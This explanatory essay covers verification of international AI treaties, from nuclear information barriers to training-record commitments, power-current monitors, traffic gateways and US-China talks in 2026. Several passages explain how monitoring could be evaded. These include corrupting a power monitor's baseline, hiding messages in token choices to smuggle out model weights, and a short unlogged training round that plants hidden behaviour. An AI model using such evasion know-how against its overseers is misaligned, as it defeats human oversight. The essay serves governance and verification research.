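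The three parties settled on an information barrier, a device that gives an inspector an agreed answer without revealing the measurements behind it. Detectors measured a closed container, and a computer in a shielded cabinet compared the readings with agreed thresholds. The inspector saw only lights, which showed whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum.

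The cabinet was the weak point. A host could rig it to give the right answer no matter what was being inspected, and an inspector could hide a recorder inside. Each side therefore wanted to examine the cabinet and didn't want the other to be the last to touch it.

The technology worked in demonstrations. American scientists at Los Alamos showed a system of this kind to Russian specialists in 2000, and a Russian laboratory at Sarov demonstrated its own in 2009. The initiative had already ended in 2002 with a draft legal agreement that neither government brought into force.

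Britain and Norway started a similar project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire any, so the British had reason to protect their designs. In a 2009 exercise the two countries swapped roles, with the Norwegians playing a nuclear power and the British inspecting it. They used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium and an information barrier that the two teams had designed together. In a second exercise, in Britain in 2010, they practised admitting inspectors to a sensitive site. The project showed that two governments could agree on a device and on procedures, but these governments were friendly and no real warhead was involved.

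Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston found a way to do without the computer in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Theirs compares the item under test with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, such as one that inspectors have picked from a deployed missile:

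1. The host works out how many neutrons should pass through a genuine warhead and reach each detector. Suppose the answer for one detector is 300.
2. The host secretly loads that detector with 700 counts in advance, so that the total will be 1,000. It does the same for every other detector, with different numbers.
3. The inspectors choose at random which set of loaded detectors goes behind the genuine warhead and which goes behind the item under test.
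4. The two sides fire neutrons through both objects. If the item is genuine, every detector reads about 1,000.

The inspectors see only a number they already knew. The host could try to pass off a fake warhead by loading one set of detectors to match it, but that set has a 50% chance of being placed behind the real warhead, where the readings would reveal the cheating. Over five rounds, the inspectors would catch a cheating host about 97% of the time.

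The 2014 paper tested the idea in computer simulations. Two years later Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico built a version that could distinguish between arrangements of metal cubes. No arms control treaty has adopted the idea.

Checking that two AI models are identical is relatively easy, because matching fingerprints show that the files are the same without revealing either one. Checking whether a model is dangerous is much harder than checking whether plutonium is weapons-grade. A treaty can define weapons-grade plutonium by its isotopes, but there is no agreed measurement that separates a safe model from a dangerous one.

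### What a treaty would have to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out one of the most detailed plans for AI. They assume rules on very large projects, which use thousands of advanced chips for months. One such rule might require developers to test every new frontier model for its ability to help build weapons of mass destruction before they release it widely. The inspectors would have four questions:

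1. Did the host do the computing work that it declared?
2. Do the declared models, data and code obey the rules?
3. Do the declared data centres also do undeclared work?
4. Does the host have hidden data centres?

A government that cheats carefully would exploit the question that inspectors answer worst. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations under each of the first three questions but only 20% of hidden data centres, that government would hide a data centre, and the treaty as a whole would give inspectors only a 20% chance of catching it.

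*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) arrives at a similar design from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work too.

### From declaration to verdict

Combining the two plans, an inspection would go roughly like this:

1. The host declares its large data centres, the chips in them and what it uses them for.
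2. While a model trains, the host regularly saves a snapshot of its weights. It gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each snapshot, and to the training data, code and logs. This is a short fingerprint of a file that shows later whether anyone changed it.
3. The inspectors pick segments of the training record at random.
4. The host brings the files for those segments into a facility that both sides trust. Computers there check the files against the fingerprints, repeat the calculation from one snapshot, and see whether it leads to the next.
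5. The same computers run agreed tests on the finished weights.
6. Only the results leave the building.

The host must commit to the whole record before the inspectors choose which segments to check, because otherwise it could prepare accurate files for only those segments. The inspectors can keep the fingerprints for years without learning anything useful about the model.

The trusted facility serves the same purpose as the shielded cabinet in the warhead inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of the facility. The inspecting side would supply the computers and guard them against tampering. The host would control the space around them, block radio signals, search people on their way out and limit how much data can leave. Harack and colleagues' version is a neutral, mutually verified data centre that the parties would build and secure together.

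Governments could also use protected hardware that already exists. Some AI chips offer confidential computing, a feature that hides data even from the machine's owner and signs a statement of which program processed it. The host would supply encrypted weights, the inspectors would supply encrypted tests, and the chip would release only the score. UK AISI has tried this on a small scale with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

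Existing chips probably aren't secure enough for use between rival governments. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's protective features in 2024. An intelligence agency with physical possession of the chips could presumably mount stronger attacks.

### How many segments to check

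Repeating a whole training run would be too expensive, so the inspectors would check a sample. If a share f of the segments is false and the inspectors check k of them at random, then

probability of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose 1% of the logged segments are false. Checking 100 finds a false one 63% of the time, and checking 300 finds one 95% of the time. The total number of segments hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a record of a million segments as for one of 20,000. The results are worse when the host cheats less:

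| Share of segments that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 27% |

Sampling therefore suits rules that a host can break only on a large scale. It would probably expose a developer who had trained a model for twice as long as a treaty allowed and faked a record to hide it, but it could easily miss a brief extra round of training that planted a hidden behaviour, because that might take up far less than 0.01% of the record.

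A host could even log that extra round honestly. Repeating the calculation would then give exactly the same result, and the inspectors would notice the problem only if they recognised the harmful examples in the training data.

If every check passes, the inspectors have good evidence that the committed data and code produced the committed weights. Passing doesn't show that the model is safe, because tests could still miss hidden behaviour. But auditors seem to have a better chance of finding such behaviour when they can search the training data, as in Anthropic's experiment, and the sampling would show a suspicious government that the data was genuine.

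### Repeating a calculation

The sampling formula holds only if the inspectors recognise a false segment when they recompute it. Rounding makes this harder in AI calculations, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. These small differences can then alter a word in the output and everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with its random choices switched off answered the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers.

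One proposed method makes a model's answers much easier to check. The company and the inspector agree on the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words. The inspector then feeds the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model and compares each token with the one the copy would have chosen. When the company was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched. When it secretly used a cheaper, compressed version of the model, the method could tell the two apart almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than producing it, because the copy can read the whole answer at once.

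The method was less sensitive when the two sides used different chips. In that case, it struggled on one model to detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words. A Chinese inspector using Huawei chips to check an American model run on Nvidia chips would have to tolerate larger differences caused by the hardware, which would make deliberate changes easier to hide.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) extends recomputation to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further. Its method divides the training into blocks, and a client's protected hardware can rerun any block separately and check whether the results match within a tolerance.

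In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the recomputation. It can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. But Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes 2,646 seconds to prove each token for a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days, and frontier models are much larger.

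*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less work but gives up certainty. The company commits to every intermediate step of a calculation, and the checker opens only a few steps along random paths from the answer back to the question. In another version, two competing servers do the same calculation. If they disagree, a referee can keep halving the calculation until it reaches the first step on which they differ, and recompute only that step. For a million steps, this would take about 20 rounds. This version could suit two rival governments, though both would have to be willing to give a server the weights.

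### Detecting undeclared work

Even a perfect record of declared work would not reveal a second model that the host trains on the same chips at night. Inspectors could look for it by monitoring what leaves the data centre and how much power the chips use.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway for every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The gateway fingerprints all the traffic, so the inspectors can later pick any piece and require the host to explain it. The host therefore can't choose which of its model's answers the inspectors check.

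One proposal addresses the risk of rigged equipment with a gateway in which no processor has to be trusted by both sides. Glass splitters divide the light in the cables so that each side can watch what the other's equipment sends, and the host can confirm that only fingerprints reach the inspectors. When the gateway needs a random number, each side commits to a number before both are revealed, and the device combines them so that neither side controls the result.

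The gateway would still leak, because a host could hide messages in its model's answers by choosing between words that the inspectors would accept as genuine rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leakage at 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that does this for its V4 model, apparently without slowing it much.

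Nobody has built the gateway yet. The design also relies on the data centre having no other way to communicate, so somebody would have to search the building for hidden cables and transmitters.

Work on power sensors is further along. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the cable that powers a single Nvidia chip. Kimpson first recorded the current while the chip was idle and while it did permitted work, which was running a finished model. A program learned the patterns in those recordings and raised an alarm when later readings differed. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within the permitted work, typically three seconds after they began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

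Kimpson also showed how a host could defeat the monitor. Adding about 90 seconds of secret training to the recordings used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The monitor raised no alarms during permitted work, so the inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. To prevent this, they would need complete control of the chip while making those recordings.

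Other prototypes learned from examples of forbidden training. According to Kimpson, the system in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on types of model absent from its examples. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% when the researchers disguised a light form of training, but adding a second test raised it to at least 98%. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter that checks for the regular rhythm of training. It caught most disguised runs within a day, though varying the amount of work in each step made it less effective.

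These are good results for a field this young. But Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest models, and the simulated cheating was not adapted to evade the detector. A government would have months to practise on a copy of the sensor. Amodo, which hosted Kimpson's chip, supplies sensing hardware and has argued for this kind of verification in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Kimpson has published the data, so others can check the result.

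### Undeclared chips

The fourth question, about hidden data centres, has the least technical answer. Baker and colleagues propose tracking advanced chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Inspectors could choose serial numbers at random from the factory's list and ask to see the matching chips. If the host had diverted 1% of the chips, 300 requests would again have a 95% chance of exposing the diversion.

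This depends on a complete list of chips. A host that makes its own chips could leave some off, and the millions of chips that companies bought before any treaty have no verified history. The IAEA already does comparable accounting for civilian nuclear material, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's tools to see which might suit AI. Nuclear inspection is easier in one respect, because ordinary businesses have little use for enriched uranium but many want AI chips.

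Satellites could help find a large hidden site, but a government could build underground or spread the work over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that spreading the work out will make developers only slightly less efficient, so inspectors would also have to look at small data centres.

The best remaining source of information is the people involved. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 712 for its first Gemini models, not counting builders and suppliers. Baker and colleagues recommend regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, with rewards for those who report violations. Many of the revelations about TikTok also came from employees. But an authoritarian government could choose a small, loyal team for a secret project, and the team could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

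### Chips made by one side

American companies design many of the best AI chips, so a Chinese inspector might suspect that a chip in the trusted facility would detect an inspection and falsify the result. An American inspector might suspect the same of a Huawei chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check a chip from design to factory and concludes that no single one gives enough protection. Harack and colleagues write that nobody can examine the full structure of a modern chip without destroying it.

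Inspectors could destroy a random sample and trust the rest, or repeat the host's calculation on chips from their own country. They could also imitate the host's chip in software. An expert told Baker and colleagues that this would take about 10,000 times as much computation, so a calculation that takes a minute on the real chip could take a week on equivalent hardware. It might still be worth doing for a few segments.

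A better approach may be to keep the verification equipment simple. Sensors, splitters and fingerprinting devices don't need the most advanced chips, so the two sides could make them together in an older factory. Cankaya's gateway is based on the same principle.

### Secrets, tests and verdicts

A facility that releases only a pass or fail for each test reveals very little about a model. A thousand tests reveal at most 1,000 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion. Such a facility also improves on the supervised readings of Western source code in Russia, because no human reviewer leaves with knowledge of a flaw.

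Some single bits of information are valuable, though. If a test shows that a country's best model can't break into a certain type of power station, its rival has learned something about that country's weapons. A government might refuse a test for that reason even if the facility leaked nothing else. Governments would more easily agree to tests for dangers that neither side wants to exploit, such as a model that helps terrorists make a virus.

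The inspectors would want to keep some test questions secret, and the host would then worry that a test was meant to extract secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides open the testing equipment to each other but keep the questions private. They also recommend research on how to prove that a secret test does what its author claims. Until such methods exist, a limit on what may leave the building protects the host.

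Showing inspectors only a pass or a fail makes the inspection safer but weaker, because auditors find hidden traits by following up odd answers. Baker and colleagues mention that AI agents could test a model repeatedly inside the facility. An agent could investigate freely and report one verdict, and both sides would then erase its memory. The inspectors would have to trust their agent's judgement without seeing its evidence, and if the model failed, they could not show the host or anyone else what the agent had found.

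The two governments might also disagree about what counts as a failure, and no verification method can settle that disagreement. CAISI has measured how often Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's claims, and Beijing could likewise ask for a test of whether American models undermine the party.

### Updates after inspection

Developers change their models often, so the host would have to commit to every new version, and the facility would have to test each one. Automatic tests make checking every version more practical than it was for Oracle's human reviewers. Inspectors could then sample the answers the company sends to its customers and use Karvonen's method to check that those answers came from the approved weights.

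This would probably work for a public service with millions of users, but it would not detect a copy of the weights that an army had modified and was running on a few dozen chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that most of their methods are not suited to small-scale use, and that a frontier model may not need wide deployment to be dangerous.

### Readiness and cost

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that cheaters could evade the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start soonest.

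Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought some external devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install. For AI in weapons, they expected only limited verification even after five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the gap between today's commercial chip security and the security needed to withstand a hostile state as still substantial, though narrowing.

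Costs vary enormously with the method:

- Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.
- Precise power monitoring might need a sensor for every chip, which means millions of sensors. One for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less exact.
- Replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips because of a security flaw would cost about $120 billion, at the $30,000 each that Baker and colleagues assume.

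The last figure is a strong argument for external devices, which inspectors could replace without touching the chips.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The leaders of the United States and China agreed to new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The two governments have not announced any plan to inspect each other's AI systems. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing therefore has good reason to disclose little.

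China and the United States held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two sides set up a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the Americans say "super intelligence" where the Chinese say AI. The next exchange was due by November, and neither side seems to have published a result.

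An incident channel could help in a crisis, but it relies on each government to report honestly. Neither announcement mentions declared data centres, commitments or tests of the other side's models.

Britain has a broader proposal. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could eventually include the methods described here, but Britain has not said who would do the checking or what they would see.

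The compact also needs the support of both Washington and Beijing. Citing Politico, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) described American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Britain is also less well placed to arrange inspections between rivals now that it struggles to see an ally's models. Anthropic launched one in September without giving UK AISI early access.

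One difficulty is that the leading country may see little need for an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says one may be unnecessary if the United States can keep its lead through export controls on chips and tight security for its model weights. American leaders also doubt that China would keep an agreement, a concern that verification addresses. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance, who was asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development and said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well.

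No government appears to have let a rival inspect one of its secret frontier models. Rivals have accepted intrusive inspection of weapons, however. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases and watched the missiles being destroyed, though each side could first remove the warheads and keep them.
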